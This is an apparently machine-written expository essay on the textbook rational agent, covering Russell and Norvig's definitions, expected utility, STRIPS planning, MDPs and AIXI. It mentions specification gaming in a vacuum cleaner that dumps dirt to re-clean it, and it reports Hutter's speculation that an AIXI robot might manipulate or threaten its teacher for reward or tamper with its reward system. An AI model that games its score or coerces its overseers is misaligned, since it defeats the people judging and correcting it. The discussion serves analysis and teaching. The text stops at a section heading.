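# How the textbook rational agent shaped AI safety, and why machine learning took less of it

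## What the textbook means by a rational agent

In artificial intelligence (AI), a rational agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses the action with the best expected result, by some standard of success. The idea has roots in economics and in the theory of decisions under uncertainty. Many students meet it in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose first edition appeared in 1995 and fourth in 2020. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, use a very similar picture. Many of their arguments concern a machine that maximizes some objective, and the trouble that would follow if the objective were wrong. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve with experience, also draws heavily on statistics, and it is much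 less clear how much it took from the idea of a rational agent.

In the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Russell and Norvig counted more than 600 universities and colleges that had adopted the first edition, and by 2023 the book's website listed 1,549 schools. AI4K12's *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a catalogue of teaching resources, describes the book as the standard textbook for undergraduate AI courses. Wide adoption doesn't show that readers accept the book's definition of the field, because a student can learn search algorithms and logic from it without ever thinking about that definition again.

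Other textbooks defined the field differently. In their second edition, Russell and Norvig sort eight definitions by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether they measure success against people or an ideal standard. Patrick Winston's 1992 textbook called AI "the study of the computations that make it possible to perceive, reason, and act", which Russell and Norvig class as rational thought. Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight (1991) wanted computers to do whatever people currently do better. This human standard is awkward because a task drops out of the field once a machine does it better than people. The two definitions classed as rational action, from books by David Poole and colleagues and by Nils Nilsson, both date from 1998, three years after Russell and Norvig's first edition.

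Russell and Norvig organized a whole textbook around this view, but they did not invent it. In their historical notes, they credit Jon Doyle with proposing in 1983 that the design of rational agents is the core of AI, and Eric Horvitz and colleagues with suggesting in 1988 that the field rest on the maximization of expected utility. In the second edition's preface, they even apologize to researchers whose subfields had become harder to recognize because of the book's organization. They treat vision and robotics as things an agent needs to reach its goals, where specialists would have called them problems in their own right.

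### Percepts, actions and a score from outside

*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig (1995), defines an agent as anything that an observer can view as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person perceives with eyes and acts with hands, and a robot uses cameras and motors. A software agent's inputs and outputs are both strings of bits. Russell and Norvig call an input a percept, and the complete history of an agent's inputs its percept sequence.

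An agent's behaviour can depend only on what it has perceived so far, so a table could describe it completely, with one row for each possible percept sequence and the agent's action. (If the agent randomizes, filling in each row takes several trials.) Russell and Norvig call this table a mapping from percept sequences to actions. Designing a good agent means putting the right action in every row, which requires a definition of "right".

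The performance measure is the standard by which outside observers score the agent's effect on its environment. Russell and Norvig rejected asking the agent to judge its own performance, since some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. They also insist on measuring over the long run, because a score for dirt removed in the first hour of the day would favour a cleaner that starts fast and then does nothing.

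According to the textbook, what is rational at a given moment depends on the performance measure, the percept sequence so far, what the agent knows about its environment, and the actions open to it. The textbook defines an ideal rational agent as one that, for any percept sequence, takes the action with the highest expected score on the performance measure, given those percepts and its built-in knowledge.

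Because the definition refers to expected performance, an agent can be rational without foreseeing every outcome. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who sees an old friend across the Champs Elysées, notes that there is no traffic, and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes him. He still acted rationally, because crossings like his nearly always succeed and he had no way to foresee the door. But failing to look for danger does not make an action rational. Someone who steps into a busy road without checking has a percept sequence with no truck in it, but a rational agent would look first, because the risk of crossing blind is high and looking raises expected performance.

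Russell and Norvig warn that an agent relying on built-in knowledge can fail when that knowledge is wrong. Their example is a dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest, because evolution built in the assumption that it would have the ball. Russell and Norvig call an agent "autonomous" only if its behaviour comes from its own experience, and they recommend giving agents enough initial knowledge to get started and the ability to learn the rest.

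The running example in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* is a vacuum-cleaning agent whose performance measure is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A footnote warns that some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. The owner wants a clean floor, which is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. By the third edition (2009), the warning had moved into the main text, and in that version the agent dumps out the dirt it has just collected and cleans it up again. The warning comes with the rule that designers should score the state they want in the environment rather than the behaviour they think will produce it.

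The 1995 exercises at the end of the same chapter award 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, the measure the footnote warns about. This flawed measure does no harm there because the simulated cleaner has only five actions (go forward, turn left, turn right, suck, switch off), and none of them brings in more dirt. Rational behavior depends on both the score and the available actions, so one cannot judge a performance measure without knowing what the agent can do.

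### Four designs for a taxi driver

So far, the chapter has described only how an agent behaves. To build one, an engineer needs an agent program, the code that turns percepts into actions. Russell and Norvig say that a program that looked up the right action in the table would behave ideally, but the table is impractical. It would need about 35^100 entries for chess, filling it in would take too much work, and the agent could not adapt if the environment changed.

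They compare four more practical designs by giving each the job of driving a taxi.

A simple reflex agent uses rules to choose an action from the current percept, such as braking when the car in front is braking. One such rule summarizes many rows of the table, but it works only when the current percept contains everything relevant. For example, a single camera image does not always show whether an older car is braking, because older cars lack the central brake light that American law later required, and their brake lights can look like their tail lights.

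A reflex agent with internal state stores information from what it perceived earlier. A driving agent needs to store only the previous camera frame to detect two red lights coming on together. To change lanes, it must also keep an estimate of where neighbouring cars are, because it cannot see them except when looking in the mirror. To update that estimate, it needs information about how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will be closer in a moment) and what its own actions do (after it moves one lane to the right, there is a gap in the lane it left).

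At a junction, even an agent with perfect knowledge of the traffic needs a destination to decide whether to turn left or right. A goal-based agent also stores a description of the situation it is trying to reach, such as being at the passenger's destination, and works out which actions lead there. Russell and Norvig regard this as a fundamental change because the program now considers the future. A reflex agent brakes when it sees brake lights because a designer worked out beforehand that braking is correct there. A goal-based agent could infer that the car ahead will slow down and that only braking avoids a collision. When it rains, the goal-based agent revises one piece of knowledge about its brakes and all the relevant behaviour changes, whereas a reflex agent needs many new rules. The goal-based agent can also find a new route when it is given a new address.

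Many routes reach the address, but a goal only distinguishes success from failure. A utility-based agent has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent can then trade speed against safety when it cannot have both, and weigh how important a result is against how likely it is to achieve it.

An agent can take either of two routes to the station. One always takes 30 minutes. The other takes 20 minutes, or 60 if there is a traffic jam, which has probability 0.2. A goal-based agent whose only goal is to arrive has no reason to prefer either route, but a utility-based agent does, and its choice depends on its utility function.

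| What the taxi cares about | Steady route | Variable route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes (fewer is better) | 30 | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 | Variable |
| Chance of arriving within 40 minutes | 1.0 | 0.8 | Steady |
| Average of minutes squared (less is better) | 900 | 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 3,600 = 1,040 | Steady |

The roads and probabilities are the same in every row. An agent that minimizes average time takes the variable route if the chance of a jam is below one in four. A passenger with a train to catch in 40 minutes should take the steady route unless the chance of a jam is zero.

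### The rule, and the theorem behind it

The general rule has the same form as the sums in the table. *Making Simple Decisions* (2011), a set of lecture slides, gives it in the textbook's style, and in slightly simpler notation it reads:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₛ P(s | e, a) U(s)

Here *e* is the evidence, meaning the agent's percepts so far, and *a* is an action it could take. P(s | e, a) is the probability of outcome *s* given that evidence and action, and U(s) is the utility of the outcome. To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. "Argmax" means the action with the highest expected utility. New evidence changes the probabilities but not the utilities. If the radio reports light traffic and the chance of a jam falls to 0.05, the variable route averages 22 minutes, which makes it even better for a taxi that minimizes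 time. The passenger with a train to catch still takes the steady route, because its expected utility is 1.0 and the variable route's is 0.95.

Instead of averaging, an agent could choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Russell and Song raise this alternative in *Rational Decisions*, their slides for an AI course at Berkeley, where they also ask where utilities come from and how anyone knows they exist. They add that worst-case reasoning needs only the order of the outcomes, whereas an average also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. In the table, for example, minutes and minutes squared put 20, 30 and 60 in the same order, but the two rows lead to opposite choices.

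The usual answer comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whom *References and Further Reading*, a bibliographical note in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, credits with inventing utility theory. Their theorem begins without any numbers for utility. It assumes only that an agent has preferences among outcomes, and among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The variable route is a lottery. *Rational Decisions*, slides from a course at Kutztown University, sets out five constraints on such preferences:

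- Orderability: of any two outcomes or lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, there is some probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- Substitutability: an agent that is indifferent between A and B is also indifferent between two lotteries that differ only in offering B where the other offers A.
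- Monotonicity: an agent that prefers A to B prefers the lottery with the better chance of A.

The argument for orderability is that an agent has to act, and in acting it treats one option as at least as good as the other. The standard argument for transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent for each swap around the circle and end up with what they had at the start, three cents poorer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own axioms usually appear under somewhat different names, such as independence instead of substitutability, but the result is the same. If an agent's preferences meet the constraints, there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

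The proof for a finite number of outcomes is short, and the taxi example can illustrate it. The best outcome (20 minutes) gets a utility of 1 and the worst (60 minutes) gets 0. By continuity, there is some chance *q* at which the passenger is indifferent between 30 minutes for certain and a gamble that gives 20 minutes with probability *q* and 60 minutes otherwise. That *q* is the utility of 30 minutes. One can measure every intermediate outcome this way and, by substitutability, replace it in any lottery with its matching gamble between best and worst. Only two final outcomes then remain, and the total chance of the best one is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its *q*. (This step treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery with the same final chances.) By monotonicity, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the larger total. That total is the lottery's expected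 utility, so the axioms imply that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The variable route has an expected utility of 0.8, so the choice depends on whether a certain 30 minutes is worth more than that. For someone who counts every minute equally, it is worth 0.75, so the variable route is better. The certain route is better for someone whose dislike of a trip grows with the square of the travel time, because 30 minutes is then worth about 0.84. It is also better for the passenger with the 40-minute deadline, for whom 30 minutes is as good as 20 and so is worth 1.

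Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences meet the axioms, and they did not show that the preferences of people, companies or programs do. The theorem also does not cover what an agent should want, so an agent that consistently prefers filthy floors to clean ones satisfies every axiom. It takes probabilities as given; Leonard Savage later derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences among actions. The person who applies the theorem decides what counts as an outcome. If "B, having just turned down A" is a different outcome from plain "B", the circle of preferences that would cost someone three cents may not be a circle. If outcomes are defined finely enough, almost any behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one that fits rules out very little.

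The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent works internally. If an agent's preferences meet the axioms, its behavior is, in the words of the Kutztown slides, "describable as maximization of expected utility". A program can fit that description without containing a utility function or calculating expected utility.

### The measure outside and the function inside

The first exercise in the 1995 chapter is about the difference between a performance measure and a utility function, and Russell and Norvig give most of the answer in the chapter itself. The performance measure is the standard that someone outside the agent uses to judge it. It does not appear in their skeleton for an agent program, and they note that an agent can often perform well without explicit knowledge of it. A utility function, when an agent has one, is part of the program, which uses it to compare actions. In the third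 edition, *Intelligent Agents* describes the utility function as "essentially an internalization of the performance measure", and adds that if the two agree, an agent that maximizes its utility is also rational according to the performance measure.

An agent's utility function may not match the outside measure of its performance. A designer can write down the wrong function, or a learning program can acquire one that nobody wrote down. The agent will then pursue its own function competently while its score on the outside measure falls. Such an agent is rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but irrational by the definition in chapter 2. The textbook uses the same word for both standards, which usually causes no problem because its examples assume that the designer copied the measure correctly.

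The 1995 chapter states, with a proof to follow, that any rational agent "can be described as possessing a utility function", and the third edition says such an agent must behave "as if" it had one. This is almost automatic for an agent that is rational in the sense of chapter 2, since it already maximizes the expected value of a score, and that score can serve as the utility function. The theorem is more useful when nobody has specified a score and only the agent's preferences are known. Either way, a rational agent need not be a utility-based agent, the fourth of the taxi designs. The third edition's counterexample is a vacuum program with a few fixed rules (suck if the square is dirty, otherwise move to the other square), which is rational in its small world but contains no utility function.

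### How much counts as an agent

Because the score is kept outside the agent and the definition doesn't restrict what the program contains, almost anything can qualify as a rational agent. Russell and Norvig count a clock as a degenerate agent whose percept sequence is empty. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the clock shows the wrong time but still acts rationally, because it has no sensors. A calculator's square-root function is also an agent. Its percepts are keystrokes and its action is to display a number. A few lines of code for Newton's method produce the right action without representing a goal.

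The textbook's table of agent types also lists a satellite-image analysis system. Its percepts are pixels, its action is to print a category for the scene, and its goal is a correct categorization. By this definition, every image classifier is an agent, even if its builders don't call it one.

Russell and Norvig knew how broad this definition was. They write that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. In the third edition they concede that viewing a calculator as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it. The fourth edition's opening section, *What Is AI?*, sets a stricter standard, under which computer agents should operate autonomously, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and "create and pursue goals". A clock doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a classifier that labels one image and stops.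 We can therefore predict almost nothing about how a system will behave from knowing that it is an agent in the 1995 sense. An argument that moves from "AI builds agents" to a claim about machines that pursue goals has changed its definition of an agent.

The 1995 chapter distinguishes the image classifier from the taxi by their environments. An environment is episodic if experience divides into separate rounds, each with a percept and then an action, and nothing done in one round affects the next, so the agent doesn't need to think ahead. The chapter lists image analysis and picking parts off a conveyor belt into bins as episodic. Chess is not episodic, because an early move limits later ones. Neither is taxi driving, which falls on the difficult side of all five of the chapter's distinctions. *Intelligent Agents* adds that many classification tasks are episodic, and that whether a task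 is episodic can depend on how it is framed. Medical diagnosis is episodic if the job is to name a disease from a list of symptoms, but not if the system also orders tests and follows the patient through treatment.

The expected-utility rule applies in both kinds of environment, but the calculation is very different. For the classifier, *s* is whether this one label is correct, while for the taxi it covers everything that follows from the turn, including the choices the taxi will face later. Calculating that is the subject of planning and of Markov decision processes, the standard model of choices made in sequence.

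*What Is AI?* gives two reasons for building the field on the rational agent. First, an account of rational action covers more than an account of rational thought, because correct inference is only one way to act well. Pulling a hand back from a hot stove, for example, takes no inference. Second, rationality has an exact mathematical definition, and researchers can sometimes derive designs from it that provably meet it. This is largely impossible when the target is human behaviour. *What Is AI?* acknowledges that perfect rationality requires too much computation in any complex environment and serves mainly as a starting point for theory.

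Then comes a larger claim. The design of machines that do the right thing, where people supply the objective that defines "right", is "so pervasive that we might call it the standard model". The section finds it in control theory, whose controllers minimize a cost function, and in operations research, where a policy maximizes total reward. Economics has its decision makers, who maximize utility or some measure of social welfare. Statistics is on the list too, since a statistical decision rule minimizes a loss function, the penalty for giving one answer when another is correct. (The same authors go on to doubt that a fixed objective is the right model in the long run.)

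Mathematically, this claim is hard to fault. A loss with a minus sign in front of it is a utility, so the rule with the lowest expected loss also has the highest expected utility. But the formula is only part of what chapter 2 describes. A statistician who fits a decision rule to a fixed set of data need not assume that the rule's answers change its next input, or that the rule persists and has goals. Some fields on the list may therefore share only the mathematics of the rational agent, so each field has to be checked separately.

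## Planning programs, from STRIPS to Markov decision processes

Early planning programs had nearly everything in the textbook's picture of an agent except probabilities and utilities. They stored a goal, a description of the world and a list of possible actions, and they worked out the result of a sequence of actions. Researchers later added probabilities and utilities, producing the Markov decision process.

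### Working backwards from a goal

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s and described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). Using a method called means-ends analysis, GPS compares the present situation with the goal and looks for an operation that would reduce the difference. If GPS cannot perform that operation yet, it makes the missing conditions a new goal and repeats the procedure.

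Russell and Norvig trace the idea to Aristotle. In his example, a man needs a covering, and a cloak is a covering, so he needs a cloak. He has to make what he needs, so he concludes that he must make a cloak. Aristotle adds that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted, as a doctor does not ask whether to heal. But Newell and Simon cared more about whether GPS's steps matched those of people solving the same problems than about whether it got the right answer, so they were not trying to build an ideal reasoner.

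Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson applied the method at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where a mobile robot named Shakey had to find its way through rooms and push boxes around. A puzzle program can store its whole world in a small table, but a robot needs many facts about doors, walls and objects. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presented a planning program whose world model is a set of logical statements, such as "box 1 is at *b*". The goal is another statement, and the program succeeds when it reaches a world model from which it can prove the goal.

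An action in STRIPS has three parts. The precondition states what must be true before the robot can act. The delete list contains statements that may stop being true afterwards, and the add list contains statements that become true. Two actions are enough for a simple example:

| Action | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(m, n) | Robot at m | Robot at m | Robot at n |
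| push(k, m, n) | Robot at m, object k at m | Robot at m, object k at m | Robot at n, object k at n |

Suppose the robot is at *a*, with box 1 at *b*, box 2 at *c* and box 3 at *d*. The goal is to have all three boxes in one place. STRIPS first tries to prove that they already are, and fails. The unfinished proof shows what is missing. If the place is *b*, for example, boxes 2 and 3 still have to be moved there.

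The program searches the add lists for an action that would supply a missing statement, and finds that pushing box 2 to *b* would do it. That push requires the robot to be at *c*, where box 2 is, so being at *c* becomes a subgoal, which goto(a, c) achieves. The program applies both actions to its model, which now has the robot and two boxes at *b*, and returns to the original goal. It handles box 3 the same way, and the finished plan is goto(a, c), push(box 2, c, b), goto(b, d), push(box 3, d, b).

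The two lists solve a problem that had held up an earlier planner by Cordell Green. Green's program did everything by logical proof, so it needed explicit rules for all the things an action leaves unchanged. *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), gives the example of a rule stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. After every step, the program might have to prove again that a box had not moved, a difficulty known as the frame problem. STRIPS avoids much of this work by assuming that whatever an action's lists don't mention stays the same. This is safe only if the lists are correct and nothing except the robot changes its surroundings.

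Fikes and Nilsson also gave STRIPS the problem of turning on a light whose switch was too high for the robot to reach. STRIPS planned for the robot to go to a box, climb onto it, climb off again, push it to the switch, climb onto it and turn on the light. This happened only in the model, since the real robot could not climb boxes or work switches. Fikes and Nilsson call the plan "interesting but non-optimal", because leaving out the needless first climb reduces it from six steps to four. The plan still fully met the program's standard for success, which was that the light be on at the end.

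In a later essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts goal-seeking programs as one form of the standard model, in which people supply an objective and the machine optimizes it. His example is a program that receives a goal and a cost function and finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Many later planners fit that description. STRIPS does not, because it stopped at the first plan that worked, although it used costs in deciding where to search next.

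### Newell's principle of rationality

A decade later, Newell (1981) tried to say in *The Knowledge Level* what researchers were assuming when they described programs like these in terms of goals and knowledge. Engineers can describe a computer at several levels, and a programmer can usually ignore the circuits. Newell proposed another level above the program, where the system is an agent with knowledge, goals and a body that can act. An observer predicts what the agent will do from what it knows and wants, without knowing how it works inside. People often do this with each other, as when they expect a friend to turn up at a restaurant because she knows where it is and said she would come.

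The law of behaviour at this level is Newell's principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Any action that leads to the goal is acceptable, even if another is better, so the principle allows the robot's extra climb. Newell adds a rule that an agent with two goals prefers actions that serve both, so a robot that also had the goal of saving effort would skip the climb.

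Newell knew that one could add more rules, such as preferences among goals, or expected-value calculations for when an agent is unsure what an action will do. He thought that no set of additions would settle every case, and he used Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* to explain why. A princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, and she signals to her lover which one to open. Even someone who knew all her goals and everything she knew could not say which door she chose, because she wants him to live but doesn't want to lose him to the other woman, and there may be no higher principle that decides between those goals.

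A decision theorist would answer that the princess has a utility function, and that her choice shows which outcome she ranks higher. Newell replies in a footnote that this abandons the aim of deriving an agent's choices from what it knows about the world, because giving it a complete set of preferences covering every possible choice amounts to writing its choices down in advance. The criticism is fair when someone observes an agent and then fits a utility function to its behaviour, but it is much weaker when an engineer chooses the function first and then has to work out which actions it favours.

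Newell's agent is close to the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook, published fourteen years later. An outsider can describe either agent without knowing how it works inside. But Newell judges actions by the agent's own goals and accepts any action that leads to them. The textbook judges actions by a score that someone else has chosen, and it requires the action with the highest expected score. The textbook's additions came from decision theory.

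### Costs and chances

The taxi could not use a goal alone to choose between two routes to the station. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld had described how to average over uncertain outcomes, but early planning research made little use of the idea. Feldman and Sproull (1977) wrote in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* that decision theory and AI had so far "presented basically competing paradigms", and they set out to combine the two.

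Their example is a hungry monkey in a room with bananas hanging from the ceiling. It can reach them by walking to a box, pushing it under the bananas and climbing up. The STRIPS light-switch task is the same puzzle with a robot in place of the monkey. Feldman and Sproull describe the monkey's actions with preconditions, add lists and delete lists, as in STRIPS, but also give them numerical values. Eating adds 200, while climbing subtracts 20, consuming the bananas subtracts 5, and walking subtracts 1 for each unit of distance. With four boxes in the room, a purely symbolic planner can produce four plans but cannot rank them. With the numbers, the best plan uses box B, and changing the penalty for pushing can make box C the best choice instead.

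They then suppose that some boxes are cardboard and will collapse under the monkey, so the planner must compare expected utilities. If giving up has a utility of zero, a meal has a utility of 195 after subtracting the disutility of eating it. Each extra percentage point of confidence that a box is wooden therefore adds 1.95 to the plan's expected utility, and the monkey should walk almost two units further for it. In Feldman and Sproull's own calculation, box C becomes the better choice once its chance of being wooden exceeds box B's by more than 0.11.

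The numbers also reduce searching. A planner can work out optimistic and pessimistic values for a plan before filling in all its details, and discard any plan whose optimistic value is below another plan's pessimistic one. In the monkey's room this eliminates three of the four boxes. Feldman and Sproull also wanted to weigh the effort of planning against its benefit. Their example is a student buying a used car, who can read advertisements, telephone sellers, test-drive cars or pay for a professional inspection. The plan is trivial, but it is hard to decide when to stop gathering information.

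Few AI researchers took up the approach at first. In 1988, Eric Horvitz, John Breese and Max Henrion argued that the field had neglected decision theory partly because early methods seemed to need too many probabilities and too much computation. New ways of drawing dependencies as graphs had made both problems more manageable. Russell credits one such method, the Bayesian networks that Judea Pearl and others developed, with much of the rise of probability in AI.

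Maximizing expected utility differs from STRIPS planning even when the goal is all or nothing. If reaching the goal has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of 0, a plan's expected utility is its probability of success. A robot might be able to get a box into the next room with two careful pushes, each of which works with probability 0.9, or with one hard shove that works with probability 0.85. If a failure ends the attempt, the careful plan succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A planner that maximizes expected utility therefore chooses the shove, while a logical planner like STRIPS accepts either plan, because each reaches the goal if its actions have the effects in their descriptions.

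### From plans to policies

That calculation assumes that the robot carries out a fixed list of actions. A real robot can look at what happened and try again, so it needs an instruction for each situation it might end up in. Such a rule is a policy, and the usual model for finding one is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of:

- a set of states *s*
- a set of actions *a*
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
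- a reward R(s, a, s′) for that step

"Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that still matters. Most versions also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives.

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected total of discounted rewards for an agent that starts there and acts as well as possible. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

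V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action, the agent averages over the states it might lead to, counting both the immediate reward and the value of continuing from there. The best policy takes an action with the highest average. This is the textbook's expected-utility rule, with the value of the next state accounting for all later choices. To solve the equation, a program can start with any guess for the values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

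In the box example, suppose that a failed careful push leaves the box where it was, while a failed shove jams it permanently. Delivery earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.95. With one careful push to go, the value is V = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 × V, which gives about 0.994. The same reasoning gives the careful route a value of about 0.94 from the start, against 0.85 for the shove. The robot should now take the careful route, although each push is no more reliable than before. If γ falls to 0.85, delay matters more, so the careful route has a value of only 0.82 and the shove is better again.

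Russell traces this kind of calculation to economics and operations research. Planning researchers adopted it in the 1990s, and in 1999 Craig Boutilier, Thomas Dean and Steve Hanks published a survey that used the MDP as a common framework for planning under uncertainty. They also kept the STRIPS practice of describing actions by what they change, now with probabilities attached. These descriptions can be much shorter than an MDP with a separate entry for every state, which soon becomes too large to write down.

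### When the best action is too hard to find

A problem with a short description can still be hard to solve. According to Russell, the algorithms from economics and operations research typically handle at most about a million states. Twenty true-or-false facts already produce more states than that (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Backgammon has about 10¹⁹ positions and Go about 10¹⁷⁰.

Some tasks can't be done perfectly with any amount of computing time. For example, an agent might receive arbitrary computer programs and score a point whenever it correctly answers whether a program will eventually stop. Each program either stops or doesn't, so a table of perfect behaviour exists in principle. But Alan Turing proved that no program can give the right answer in every case, so no machine can produce the whole table.

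In the 1950s, Simon had offered an alternative to perfect rationality. He argued that people "satisfice", meaning they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house may decide on an acceptable price and sell to the first buyer who offers it. If no offers come close, the seller lowers the price. STRIPS satisfices in this sense, since any plan that reaches the goal is good enough.

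An agent has to stop calculating at some point and follow a rule, even if satisficing is treated as maximization with the cost of searching included. On that view, the seller stops because another month of waiting would cost more than it is likely to bring in. But working out how much more search is worthwhile also takes time, and so does deciding how long to spend working that out.

Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different way out in 1995, which they called bounded optimality. They moved the maximization from the agent's actions to the choice of its program. For a given machine *M* and a class of environments *E*, the bounded-optimal program is

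l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs *l* that can run on *M*

where V is the expected score of the machine when it runs program *l* in those environments. The score includes the effects of being slow. A chess program that needs a year to find the perfect move loses on time, so a program that finds a decent move in a minute is better. The program does not have to reason about its own limits, because the comparison between programs has already taken them into account. The best program can change when the hardware gets faster, and finding it may be extremely hard. But unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality never demands something the machine cannot do.

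### Competence without a plan

In the 1980s, several researchers argued that planning was the wrong starting point. Rodney Brooks built mobile robots at MIT out of layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each of which connected sensors fairly directly to motors. The robots had no central model of the world and no explicit goal. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote a program that played a video game by responding to what was happening around its character, without planning ahead. They argued that people get through much of everyday life the same way, by reacting to their surroundings.

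The slowness of STRIPS helps explain why this was attractive. It took 66 to 123 seconds of computing time to find plans of four to six steps, most of it spent proving theorems. (Fikes and Nilsson attached little importance to the exact times, since much of the code was not optimized.) Somebody could move the box while the program was still planning. Faster planners made this less of a problem. Russell and Norvig report that the algorithms in their 1995 edition could produce plans of only dozens of steps, while those in the 2003 edition reached tens of thousands. But a fast planner can still fail if its model of the room is wrong.

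Fikes and Nilsson had already answered one version of the objection, from some colleagues who thought it would be easier to program a robot with every procedure it would ever need than to have it assemble procedures for itself. They replied that any such collection is finite, and that a robot with a planner can also handle tasks just beyond it by combining actions it already has. Brooks's robots were good at what he had built them to do, but they could not accept a new task as Shakey could.

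Russell and Norvig answer that reflex agents can be rational too, like the vacuum program with its few fixed rules, and their preface includes reactive agents among the designs the book covers. This reply works, but it means that calling an agent rational implies nothing about what happens inside it. Brooks could accept the definition and go on building robots without goals, while an observer using Newell's principle could still find it convenient to say that the robots wanted to avoid the walls.

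The MDP further narrows the gap between planners and reflex agents. Once a program has solved the Bellman equation, its policy is a table with an action for each state, and a robot that follows the table is a reflex agent. Someone watching it push boxes couldn't tell whether a planner had computed the table or an engineer had written it by hand. But if someone wants the boxes in another room, a robot that still has its model of the world can compute a new policy, while a robot that has only the table will keep pushing them to the old place.

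## AIXI and the agent foundations programme

The planners described so far needed a person to supply a model of their world. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what the best agent would be if it started without such a model but could compute without limit. His answer, AIXI, is the textbook's rational agent with the practical limits removed. Unlimited computing does not make the question trivial. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter points out that it would make perfect chess easy but would not help anyone drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has defined those problems exactly.

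Hutter's original paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, takes the study of intelligent agents as the general framework for AI and cites the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook for it. AIXI's mathematics comes from other sources. Its planning uses Bellman's equation, and its learning uses a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) credits the agent view with bringing order to AI's many problems, but calls it "only a framework" because it has no general theory of how an agent should learn about an unknown environment. He meant AIXI to supply that theory.

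### The formula

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle *k* the agent sends an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ. The reward is a number, perhaps 1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. The agent's life lasts *m* cycles, and it chooses each action by this rule:

aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) W

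W = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), over all programs *q* for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The second line contains the agent's beliefs. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each program *q* is a hypothesis about the environment. It takes the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves its weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more. W is the total weight of all programs that would produce a particular history. AIXI learns by dropping programs from this sum when they contradict what it has seen.

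In the first line, each Σ averages over the possible next percepts, and each max picks the best action at that point. The sums and maxes alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next.

Suppose that only two programs still fit the agent's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is true, action B earns 10 if the longer one is true, and each earns nothing otherwise. With one cycle left, AIXI takes B because its expected reward is 1.11 and A's is 0.89, even though B will probably earn nothing.

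With two cycles left, the agent can use what it learns in the first cycle to choose its second action. If B earns nothing, the first program must be true, and the agent switches to A. Starting with B therefore has an expected total reward of (1/9) × 20 + (8/9) × 1 = 3.11. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could expect at most 2.22, by choosing B twice.

AIXI follows the expected-utility rule exactly. Russell and Norvig kept the performance measure outside the agent, but AIXI receives its score as part of its percepts and maximizes it, whatever produced it. Hutter considered what might happen if AIXI were put into a humanoid robot with a human teacher, and one possibility he listed was that it would manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. He thought the robot would probably not "take drugs" by tampering with its own reward system, because that would lead to death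 and therefore little long-term reward.

### A score for every agent

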